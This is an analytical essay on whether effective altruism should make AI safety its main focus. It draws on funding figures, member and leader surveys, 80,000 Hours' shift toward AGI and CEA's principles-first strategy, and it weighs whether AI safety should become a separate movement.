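# Should effective altruism become primarily an AI safety movement?

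## How AI safety grew inside effective altruism, and how much of the movement it now takes up

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources, and the movement that formed around that idea about fifteen years ago. Its followers give part of their income to charities that researchers have judged unusually cost-effective, or choose careers by the good they expect to do in them. The movement has no leader or membership roll, but it has shared institutions. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs an online forum and the main conferences, known as EA Global, and supports local groups. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder with ties to the movement. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

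People in EA sort their work into cause areas, which are broad problems to work on or fund. The main ones are global health and poverty, animal welfare, and existential risk, which covers threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. To choose between them, EA's followers usually ask how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much extra effort would help. Cause neutrality is the commitment to choose by such comparisons rather than by prior attachment to a cause. A cause-neutral movement could put nearly all its resources into one problem if the comparison favored it, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the comparison does favor it.

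AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend (misalignment). Unlike EA's other causes, it had no established movement for EA to join. Governments and charities were fighting malaria, and economists were running randomised trials of aid programmes, before anyone called themselves an effective altruist. Animal protection societies date back to the early nineteenth century. A few computer scientists had warned about superhuman machines since the 1960s, but the people who made AI safety a field in the 2000s and 2010s came largely from EA and from the rationalist community, a neighbouring circle formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. EA donors paid for much of the early research, and many of the recruits came through EA conferences and student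 groups.

eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended EA Global in New York in October 2026, as telling the news agency AFP that without those pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". That probably goes too far, since capable chatbots would have alarmed some people anyway, but AI safety did depend on EA. If EA had abandoned both malaria and AI safety in 2015, the large international funders would have kept buying nets, while AI safety would have lost a good part of its staff and money.

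Two events in November 2022 then loosened the ties between AI safety and EA. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, destroying the fortune and reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been EA's most famous donor and was later convicted of fraud. ChatGPT was released the same month, and from 2023 governments and newspapers were discussing AI risk. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, so a person could now build a career in the field without encountering EA. Meanwhile, EA organisations, including the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, moved further towards AI. The size of the shift across the whole movement depends on what one measures.

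### Conferences and money

Existential risk received more attention than any other cause on EA Global's main stages in 2023. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that 33% of the main-stage content dealt with matters common to all causes, such as how to compare them. Of the rest, 64% concerned existential risk, 21% global health and development, and 15% animal welfare. Existential risk therefore made up about 43% of all main-stage content. That figure is an upper limit for AI's share because it includes pandemics and other dangers. It also excludes workshops and meetups, where more of the content belongs to no single cause. CEA also devoted its 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities, and dropped the theme the following year.

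Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. The 2023 breakdown is now old, but he gave the same description in November 2026, when he told AFP that AI safety is the cause with the most emphasis "right now".

As a counterpoint, he said in the same interview that for many years global health and development had received "much more money than AI".

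Public grant records are a poor test of whether AI safety has taken money from other causes. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco Rubens (2025) first concluded that EA grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022 and that AI and other long-term priorities were squeezing global health. He withdrew some of his conclusions, including the overall decline, after readers supplied missing data. One reader calculated from his figures that global health funding fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024 while funding for long-term risks fell by 13%, which does not support his claim about global health. Within Open Philanthropy's grants for long-term risks, Rubens found that funding for AI had risen and funding for the rest had stayed about the same. But the funder's public database may have lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, so the most recent trend is the least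 reliable.

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) is a better source because Moore asked the organisations themselves. He works at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and he tracks more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money according to EA principles. Together they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. His estimates of where the money went are rough, and he made them with the help of an AI model.

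| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations (about $2 billion) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving alone (about $1 billion) | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| All except Coefficient Giving | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | 40% | 20% | 10% |

On these numbers, Robinson is right about funding as a whole, with roughly $1 billion going to global health and $600 million to all catastrophic risks, including AI. A few funders active in AI did not report, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. Much of the gap comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs all its money to global health and moved about $490 million in 2025, not counting what Coefficient Giving gave through it. Coefficient Giving itself already gave the most to catastrophic risks. Funding for catastrophic risks more than doubled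 from 2024, when it was only about 20% of a smaller total.

Both sides have grown very quickly since then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and supporting people for one cause), and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across that portfolio. One grant of $160 million, its largest ever in AI safety, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

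In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year to $1 billion, about level with its AI safety funding for 2026. On 30 November it promised a further $3.5 billion over two years, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell's other donors and Coefficient Giving's other health grants probably keep global health ahead overall, but "much more" is less accurate than it used to be. It is unclear how long health funding will stay this high. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), published in September 2026, described the funder's increased giving to global health and wellbeing as "a temporary surge", meant to prepare the field for new donors.

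AI safety's share of the movement's money differs from its share of conference time partly because AI safety and global health need different resources. Reid cites a recent $62.6 million grant that pays for more than 16 million mosquito nets in four Nigerian states. Very few of the people who hand out the nets will ever attend EA Global. AI safety depends on researchers and policy staff, and Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects there than people to work on them. A movement could quite easily give most of its money to health while steering most of its members' careers toward AI.

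### What members and leaders want

AI risks and global health tied for first place in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which analysed about 1,850 responses to the movement's regular survey. Of the respondents, 35% called AI a top priority, 30% global health, and 21% animal welfare. About 70% put each of the first two at or near the top. Global health led clearly in the first such survey, in 2015. AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey began to ask about them, and they are the only causes to have gained since 2022.

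Respondents' priorities varied with their engagement in EA. Those who considered themselves highly engaged would give 38.9% of EA's resources to longtermist causes (those aimed at the long-run future, including catastrophic risks in this survey) and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement was the strongest predictor of a person's priorities. The survey data cannot show whether involvement changes people's minds or whether people who care less about AI become less involved. These explanations would have very different implications for a movement that prides itself on open comparison.

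Effective altruism's leaders lean further toward AI safety than the rest of the movement, but less than its reputation would suggest. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at an invitation-only meeting for those who lead or fund EA community building. On average, they wanted 26.8% of financial resources to go to AI, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farmed animals. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. AI's average share was similar to what leaders gave it in 2019, while the shares for global health and farmed animals had risen.

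This survey is weak evidence of what EA's leadership thinks, because it had only 25 respondents, they had half an hour, and the organisers had chosen them with branding and funding in mind. Robinson has pointed to a worse problem. If CEA uses such surveys to justify a focus on existential risk, and then invites more people from that field to the next meeting, the next survey will tend to repeat the same opinion. Funding may have a similar effect, because organisations that depend on one large donor have reason to find its priorities persuasive.

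### A movement that is growing again

The effective altruism movement has recently been growing again. Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, after the collapse of FTX, but in February 2026 CEA reported growth of 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. The number of people who had taken at least one step to explore EA rose from 47,000 to 58,000, the number with repeated involvement from 8,000 to 10,000, and the number starting to act on EA principles in a substantial way from 3,900 to 4,900. CEA reports each of these increases as 25%. A narrower group, former participants now in recognisably high-impact jobs, grew by a fifth to about 2,700.

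These figures count people who use CEA's services, not all effective altruists. Attendance at EA Global rose by 28%, to 2,943, while the number of people who logged in to the forum rose by 1%. For 2026, Robinson and his chief of staff (2026) set a lower growth target of 10–15% at each level so that staff could prepare for a larger expansion from 2027. The growth figures do not separate people by cause, but they weaken the argument that EA should become an AI movement because the multi-cause version is dying anyway.

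### Anthropic's fortune

Giving by Anthropic's founders may soon make all the sums above look small. The company, which makes the Claude AI models, filed to go public in October 2026 and began trading on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. It has long had ties to EA. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student, according to Moore, though he now keeps his distance from the movement. When the company filed, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the seven founders' stock at about $99 billion. At the listing price, the 80% they have pledged to give away was worth $112 billion.

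Staff have pledged shares as well. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate of $23 billion from employees, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares at a price of $95. If only a tenth of that $76 billion went to causes EA favours, spread over ten years, it would come to $760 million a year, excluding anything from the founders. That is more than a third of everything Moore's organisations moved in 2025.

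This money may not arrive. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and restrictions could limit the founders' share sales for up to a year. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the donor-advised funds that some of them use are not required to pay out each year. By 23 November the share price had already slipped to $87.64.

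No one knows which causes would gain, either. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that some observers expect charities with EA connections to benefit most, but those charities work on everything from malaria to wild animals. There is reason to doubt that people who build AI will give most of their money to AI safety, because the field is short of people who could spend it well, whereas GiveWell can fund a wider range of programmes by lowering the standard they must meet, as it did earlier in 2026. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced a promise to use some of that wealth to pay for nets.

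Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the field's next round of funding to the stock market listings of AI companies. That would be awkward, because researchers whose job is to find fault with those companies would depend indirectly on their share prices for funding.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether EA should become an AI safety movement are usually asking one of three things. One is what EA's members should work on. That depends on where the next person or dollar does the most good, and the answer can differ between a machine-learning engineer and a nurse, or between a career and a donation.

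Another question is what EA's shared institutions should promote. Someone may be sure that AI is the most important problem and still want EA Global and the forum to stay open to every cause, which is CEA's policy, perhaps because that openness is how people change their minds. Someone else may think it wasteful, or a little dishonest, for institutions to advertise a breadth of causes that their leaders no longer believe in.

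Whether AI safety should recruit under EA's name depends more on how people respond to the name than on how important AI is. The name may attract able and altruistic recruits, or it may put off engineers and officials who care about AI but have no interest in a philosophy of giving. FTX and the political attacks of 2026 have made the name a greater disadvantage.

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, EA leaders gave AI the largest single share of resources, but leaned slightly against promoting AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas. They agreed with doing so significantly less than the previous year's group had, though that may be because the two groups included different people. They also strongly agreed that most AI safety outreach should leave EA out.

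## Should effective altruism put AI first or stay open between causes?

The case for putting AI first, as its supporters usually make it, rests on four claims:

1. People and money should go wherever they do the most good.
2. The transition to advanced AI has higher stakes than any other problem, and it may come soon.
3. An extra person or dollar does more good there than elsewhere.
4. EA's shared institutions, and not only its individual members, should therefore specialise in AI.

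Cause neutrality is the principle that people and money should go where they do the most good, and hardly anyone in EA disputes it. The claims about stakes and extra effort depend on evidence, which is thin. The conclusion about institutions does not follow from the other claims and needs a separate argument.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours is the clearest example of an EA institution acting on all four claims. It had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, while still advising people on many others. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as a human expert. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Few people had worked on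 the risks, and governments had not yet settled the laws and norms, so there was still time to influence them. The organisation also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well while covering everything else.

80,000 Hours would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it would do less to build the EA community. About 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 had focused on AI, and it expected that share to rise to about 80% over the next two years. The job board would still list roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but staff would spend less time looking for them. Old articles would stay online, and the general career guide would still come out as a book. New work had to help AI go better, but it could still cover pandemics and nuclear weapons. Bowerman did not think that everyone trying to do good should work on AI, and he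 pointed people with other interests to two smaller advice groups, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

Several of the critics in the comment thread shared his view of AI but worried mainly about recruitment. An organiser of the University of Chicago's EA group expected to stop sending new students to 80,000 Hours, because those who had not yet chosen a cause would get advice that led to only one. The man who managed the French translation of the career guide wrote that he would have skipped a website about AI when he first looked for advice. He found EA through the general site, and in 2024 the largest share of his donations went to AI.

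Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, guessed that the change would bring at least slightly fewer people into EA. She hoped to reach older people and people already interested in AI, and argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good. CEA's programmes grew in 2025 despite the change, but CEA's figures don't measure how many people lost interest on 80,000 Hours' home page.

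Other commenters asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI progress stalled. Koehler replied that its reputation might well suffer, but that slower progress would probably be better for the world. Someone else noted that being right early would also earn credibility. AI progress has not stalled since March 2025, so this risk now looks smaller.

The hardest request to meet came from a commenter called untanglerfish, who wanted a public commitment to return to the broader mission if short timelines proved false. The commitment might apply, for instance, if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models had failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Bowerman had promised to work out which signs would show that the strategy was failing, but he gave no figures and set a fairly high bar for changing course.

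Later statements make it harder to see what would count as failure. One version of the announcement on the organisation's website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), puts the arrival of AGI "within the next decade", while the original gave 2030. In January 2026 the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* described how forecasts had lengthened in the second half of 2025, partly because reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and reward, was proving very inefficient for the largest models. It concluded that even long timelines are short for planning purposes. That may be true, but if a ten-year forecast supports the same strategy as a five-year one, longer forecasts would not give the organisation a reason to return to its earlier strategy.

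### How strong is the case for AI itself?

Some of the evidence for 2030 was weaker than it looked. Bowerman had cited a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website. A commenter objected that an AI could meet the question's criteria by passing a few tests and assembling a model car, even if it couldn't replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy, but he had included it mainly to show how much expectations had changed. A colleague put the forecast at about 2057 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. The announcement also relied on an analysis of the limits to scaling AI and on the views of people at AI companies, who know more than outsiders but have reasons to be optimistic about their own products.

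Even if AGI is close, AI may not be the best use of the next dollar. A commenter who works on AI full-time argued that existential risk ranks first only for people who give great weight to future generations. He thought malaria charities and campaigns for farmed animals look more cost-effective if only the people and animals alive now are counted. Several people replied that objecting to being killed by a machine doesn't require any particular philosophy. That is true, but work on AI could still be less cost-effective, because a terrible danger can also be very expensive to reduce.

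One reply estimated that if a few billion dollars of campaigning could delay AGI by a year, and the delay gave everyone alive another year, each year of healthy life would cost roughly $1, far less than through any health charity. The estimate assumes that extinction would otherwise follow and that money can buy the delay. Nobody has measured either, and most of the disagreement about AI's cost-effectiveness is over guesses of this kind.

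Another critic doubted that preventing extinction is good if the surviving civilisation spreads factory farming across the galaxy. 80,000 Hours answered that it counts the permanent entrenchment of bad values among the risks of AI, so preventing that is part of the cause. The answer is fair, but it makes the cause much broader than stopping AI from killing people.

The claim that AI safety has received little attention was more convincing in March 2025 than it is now, after the surge in Coefficient Giving's funding. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote that the field's supply of recruits had already become strong. He pointed to the growth of research fellowships and to technical safety jobs that, at some employers, could start at around $1 million a year including equity. He also expected billions of dollars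 in new donations from people whose wealth depends on AI.

A larger field can still be the best place for extra effort if the problem is big enough, and global health is becoming more crowded too. But the growth of AI safety changes who should act on the argument. The field lacks people more than money, so a talented recruit may still make a large difference, while a donor with $5,000 is adding to a very large pool of funding. If a laboratory offers a million dollars for a safety post, someone competent will probably take it whether or not EA sends a candidate. An extra person is likely to matter more in jobs that pay badly or attract hostility, such as public campaigning.

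So the argument about extra effort is better suited to an organisation that advises on careers than to a movement that also directs donations.

### CEA's case for staying open

Robinson set out the opposing policy in August 2024, six months after he took over CEA. He calls it principles-first: CEA promotes a way of deciding how to help, and puts that above any single cause or set of causes. He named four principles:

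- Scope sensitivity means caring more about a problem when it affects more individuals.
- Impartiality means helping those who need it most, even if they are far away or unlike oneself.
- Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true, even when the answer is unwelcome.
- Recognition of trade-offs means accepting that time and money spent on one thing are not available for another.

Robinson thinks that people who share these principles but work on different problems improve each other's thinking. AI safety advocates, for example, have asked experienced animal-welfare campaigners how to win regulation and get companies to adopt voluntary standards. Malaria campaigns would attract people to malaria work without leading them to question whether malaria was the right choice.

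He cited a 2019 survey as evidence that people do change their minds. In it, 42% of respondents had a different top cause from the one they had when they joined EA, and he inferred that thousands had switched. But the figure is old, and it does not show which causes people moved to, or whether arguments persuaded them or they followed their friends and the available jobs. If most of them moved to AI, supporters of an AI-first movement could cite the same number.

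Robinson's own history can also be read two ways. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy, drawn by its search for the most effective ways to give, and managed grants in global health and farm animal welfare. At first he saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He changed his mind after many hours talking with people who shared his values but disagreed with him about causes. Many were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

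His story suggests that a movement open to several causes can recruit people for AI safety whom a direct appeal would miss, and so does the French translator's. But Robinson's story is one man's account, and he now runs the organisation whose policy it supports. It also gives people who care only about AI a reason to keep the other causes just to attract recruits, which would be rather cynical. Robinson rejects that approach. He hopes that CEA will help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI, but he also values what EA's principles lead people to do for animals and human health.

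He wanted some groups to promote principles and others to recruit for particular causes, and was not confident that either approach was much better. CEA's board had been open to a different direction when it was looking for a chief executive. Eight days after 80,000 Hours announced its change, Robinson and Howie (2025) confirmed in *Stewardship* that CEA would keep to its principles "rather than becoming an AI org". Oscar Howie, Robinson's chief of staff, had already commented under 80,000 Hours' announcement that its leaders were putting EA principles into practice.

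### Which institutions should specialise?

CEA and 80,000 Hours agree that people should follow the evidence when choosing between causes, and that AI is critically important. They disagree about what a shared institution owes people who reach a different conclusion.

A commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement argued that EA needs at least one organisation giving career advice across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another countered that EA also urgently needs excellent advice on AI careers, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate for that too. Both have a point, so the practical question is which gap others could fill more easily. Probably Good already offered general advice, but nobody could quickly replace the public trust and search rankings that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years.

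The most useful distinction in the thread came from someone who was fairly relaxed about the change. He thought that an organisation has a greater duty to make room for different causes when it is close to a natural monopoly. Several groups can give career advice at once, but a forum is valuable largely because everyone uses the same one, and few universities have enough interested students for two EA groups. A student who cares about animals could go elsewhere if 80,000 Hours specialised, though she would lose something, but she would have no comparable alternative if the EA Forum did the same. On this view, 80,000 Hours could be right to specialise and CEA right to refuse, even if both held identical beliefs about AI.

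MacAskill compares EA to the start-up investor Y Combinator to show that a movement can be neutral between causes and still focus mostly on one. Y Combinator admits whichever companies it expects to make the most money, in any industry, and MacAskill says something like 90% of its recent companies have focused on AI. The only source he could find gave "over 50%", for the winter 2024 intake. Even the lower figure supports his point, because it means that an investor open to any industry still chose mostly AI companies.

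The comparison supports CEA more than an AI-first movement. Y Combinator still considers companies in every industry, so it can notice when the best opportunities move to another industry. An investor that accepted only AI companies might make the same choices this year and miss the next move. Y Combinator also learns fairly soon whether it was right, because its companies either make money or fail. EA has no such test of whether it chose the right cause, which is a reason to keep more people who disagree. MacAskill himself thinks it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to go all-in on AI, though he also worries that "principles-first" can become an excuse for keeping the old causes.

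When a critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis finished, Koehler answered that it was "not done". Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups carried out with AI's help, the rights of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment. Choices among these problems could matter a great deal, but they do not include whether the next graduate should work on malaria instead of AI.

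### How open is CEA in practice?

CEA's neutrality is harder to defend in its details. When CEA has to choose between causes, it relies partly on the views of people in key roles at EA organisations, though Robinson worries that surveys of these leaders are self-reinforcing. Asked whether CEA should listen to the wider community instead, Robinson replied that the community's weighted views should count but raise the same problem. If organisations make it easier for people with certain priorities to take part, the community's priorities are partly a result of earlier decisions.

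A commenter on his post traced the influence of funders in the same way, arguing that the projects CEA can get money for affect who wants to work there, and that the staff then decide which experts to trust. He wrote that existential risk did not become more important when Sam Bankman-Fried started giving money away, or less important when the fraud came out. He also proposed published rules to protect the shared institutions, and wanted funders to stop judging community builders by which causes their recruits chose.

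CEA cannot simply dismiss this, because its funder had a part in the theme of the 2024 Bay Area conference. Robinson and Howie consider dependence on one donor a serious danger to EA. CEA has since merged with EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds open to outside donors. The most successful, the animal welfare fund, raised $9.9 million in 2025. That is good progress for a small fund, but not enough to free EA's institutions from Coefficient Giving's preferences.

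In May 2026 a former CEA manager confirmed part of the commenter's suspicion. He ran CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, and wrote that groups were judged mainly by looking for members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a financial reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise. He now thinks this was a mistake and believes the practice is still fairly common, though he was not sure.

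His broader criticism was that CEA's pursuit of growth undermines the open inquiry CEA is supposed to protect. It is easier to attract people who already agree with EA's conclusions than people who accept its principles but doubt where they lead. The doubters get fewer opportunities and drift away, so growth leaves the movement more uniform. He would judge CEA first by whether people in EA really question their beliefs, and only then by the movement's size. Robinson and Howie anticipate some of this in CEA's strategy. They reject growth at all costs and list damage to the community's culture and thinking among the dangers. But they still made growth the cornerstone of their plan, and growth is much easier to measure than whether people honestly question their beliefs.

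Koehler disagreed with the former manager's claim that EA was dying. She replied that long-standing members may have left the forum and their local groups, but they still work on important problems, donate, and argue with each other about how to do the most good. She accepted that EA feels less like an open question than it did, and attributed this to short AI timelines, which leave less time for debate. If she is right, urgency about AI is weakening the habit of inquiry even in institutions that have not formally put AI first.

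In February 2026, Robinson and Howie recommitted CEA to the principles-first approach and promised much more ambitious growth targets from 2027. But CEA's forum, where much of EA's public debate takes place, shrank from about five full-time staff to two during 2025, and to just over one and a half in 2026. The manager who left the forum team in 2026 was not convinced that EA was still doing well at working out what does the most good. Based on conversations inside CEA, she expected its next strategy to start covering that work as well as putting conclusions into practice.

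Growth is no longer the main aim of the forum's remaining staff. They have not yet settled on a measure to replace it, but their best guess is to count how often people change their minds. Counting changes both towards AI and away from it would give CEA better evidence for its policy than a survey from 2019.

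## Should AI safety be a movement of its own?

Even if CEA keeps the shared institutions open to every cause, AI safety could leave them and have its own conferences, student groups, donors and name. EA would then treat it much as it treats global health, as a large outside field in which some EA members work. Some people want this to protect EA, because they fear that AI will crowd out every other cause. Others want it to help AI safety, because they think EA's name and philosophy put off good recruits.

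### Protecting EA from AI safety

In the summer of 2023, a student who had recently resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group explained his resignation in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after getting involved, he had gone to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He came home convinced, and took several months to notice that he hadn't examined the arguments. Later he led an introductory course and asked the participants to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health, and two chose AI safety, neither of whom had any background in AI. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the others.

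He thought such courses filter people as well as persuade them. Students who like the weeks on charity and animals but doubt the weeks on AI may decide that EA has no place for them, leaving a group that cares more and more about AI. That would help explain why the most engaged people in the EA Survey lean towards longtermist causes. But he knew only Columbia's group well, and he suspected he was overrating the influence of the people who lead the courses.

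William MacAskill replied in the comments that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, and that a local group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. His best guess at a remedy was to give AI safety its own movement, now that it was big enough. He described it as "more homegrown" than EA's other causes. If AI had separate institutions, he thought, EA could focus again on the question of how to do the most good, with several possible answers.

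He feared that AI safety would otherwise "eat" EA. He wanted far more resources to go into AI safety, but he thought EA would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI attracted so much attention that it was no longer neglected, or if the case for AI safety proved wrong in important ways. AI progress has not slowed since 2023, but the field has attracted a lot of money and attention, so his reason for keeping EA distinct is now somewhat stronger.

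Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, drew the same idea as overlapping circles. He would have liked EA and AI safety each to grow into new areas instead of into each other, until AI safety was related to EA in roughly the way animal welfare is. He called this rough speculation. In reply, the philosopher Michael Plant compared EA to a university. People come to find out what they could do, choose a path and leave, and the university still matters because new students keep arriving. He expected AI safety to form its own ecosystem, so that people who cared about it would no longer need EA.

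Plant's comparison works better for students than for staff. He acknowledged that some people have to stay and think about the options, and in EA those people also run the conferences and raise the money. If everyone convinced by the case for AI safety left, newcomers would hear about it mainly from people who had rejected that case or were still unsure, which would make EA a worse place to compare causes.

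EA could lose global health as a cause without anyone deciding to drop it, because the people who work on it can leave most easily. A commenter on Barnes's post estimated that EA had spent $400 million on global health in 2021, when development assistance for health came to nearly $70 billion, so they have plenty of other places to go. The same commenter had met global health people at EA Global who were no longer sure that the event was for them. Another commenter had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth applying. They expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health, which he took to mean 100 to 150 people. That was enough for him, but he would have hesitated at half that number.

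One commenter, who had reached AI safety through EA's principles, replied to MacAskill that pushing such people and their work out of EA would be "anathema to the movement". The commenter added that EA's early attention to AI was a reason to trust its methods. The commenter also feared that AI safety would take over EA, but wanted to prevent this by investing more in EA's fundamentals. This is a good objection to excluding AI from EA, but MacAskill had not proposed that. People who work for an independent AI safety movement could still come to EA Global, just as people who work for malaria charities can.

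AI safety and the rest of EA might also lose ideas by separating. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted Barnes's circles to overlap more. Alignment researchers mostly study whether AI will serve human interests, and he thought animal advocates could tell them a lot about other sentient species. He also thought people who know global health could test a claim common among those who want AGI as soon as possible, that the world needs it to become healthier and richer. David Manheim, another commenter, had found that many AI safety people in EA didn't accept cause neutrality and just wanted to prevent a near-term catastrophe. He was glad of their work, as he was glad that global health agencies work on pandemics. Miller's examples require people from different causes to meet, but a shared conference and forum would be enough for that, without AI safety recruiting students through EA.

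### Recruiting without EA

Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist part of EA, called EA and longtermism "not a crux for saving the world" in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). A crux is a belief that a person's conclusion depends on. If advanced AI could plausibly kill people who are alive today, people can want to prevent that without having a theory about future generations or an interest in effective charity. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, another EA Forum post, makes a similar point about existential risk in general. Zabel wrote her first version for a retreat in July 2022, before FTX collapsed, so she was not trying to distance herself from the scandal.

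Someone can think AI is dangerous enough to work on without thinking that this is the best possible use of their career. AI safety organisations need people who are good at the work and want it to succeed, whether or not they rank AI above every other cause. A recruiter who first asks them to accept EA will lose some of them.

In June 2023, an organiser who had run Stanford's EA group and then spent a year helping to set up AI safety groups around Boston put numbers on this loss. At MIT, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with what the organiser considered similar outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who had done very well in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI programmes, and very few in EA's. The pattern was roughly the same at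 Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though the organiser guessed the ratios were slightly lower. Graduate students and professors were also more willing to join in.

The post called these results "experimental data", but nobody had assigned students or organisers to one kind of group or the other. Many people at MIT like computers, which may have favoured the AI groups. The organisers may also have put more energy and talent into those groups, even if they put up as many posters for each. ChatGPT's release and the FTX collapse both happened in that academic year, so interest in AI would have risen, and EA's appeal would probably have fallen, whatever the groups called themselves. EA people also ran many of the AI groups' activities and wrote much of the reading, so the comparison cannot show how an AI safety group would do without EA's support.

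Applying to a course is also weak evidence that a student will make a career in the field. The organiser admitted that the groups were too new to judge by their long-term results, and that many of the people likely to matter most had come to AI through EA. The figures do support the modest claim that, at a technical university, a course about AI attracts more technical students than a course about doing good. This is unsurprising but important, because the field needs engineers.

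### Campus groups in 2026

Much of the student recruitment has since moved out of EA. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Open Philanthropy was handing its funding of AI safety student groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation that began in 2024 as an offshoot of CEA. The fellowship gives student organisers money and mentors, and Kairos reports that it has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos also runs SPAR, a research training programme that received 6,000 applications in a recent round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. About 80 people have taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after Kairos's programmes. In 2026, Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

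AI safety can evidently recruit on a large scale without EA's name. It is harder to say whether it grew because it dropped the name, since Kairos reports that many applicants cite recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The number of strong applications has also risen more slowly than the total. Some of the 80 would surely have found their jobs anyway, though Kairos believes it deserves credit for a large share of them.

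Only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group in July 2026, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026). At the other 63, a potential founder has to learn about AI safety without a group to explain it, and then find out that organisations like Kairos offer support. Chin and Rodskog list EA Global among the places where potential founders learn of this support, so EA probably still supplies some founders for groups that don't carry its name. The home page of the Virginia AI Security Initiative, which Chin founded at the University of Virginia, makes the case for AI safety, including existential risks, without mentioning EA.

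CEA's programmes also grew in 2025, so there is no sign so far that independent AI safety groups have starved EA of people.

### What recruits may miss

Ten weeks after proposing that EA and AI safety grow apart, Barnes (2023) mildly opposed part of this change in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. EA organisations were talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy had renamed Zabel's team to match. Barnes thought the new language might attract more resources but worsen the community's thinking and set back longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes.

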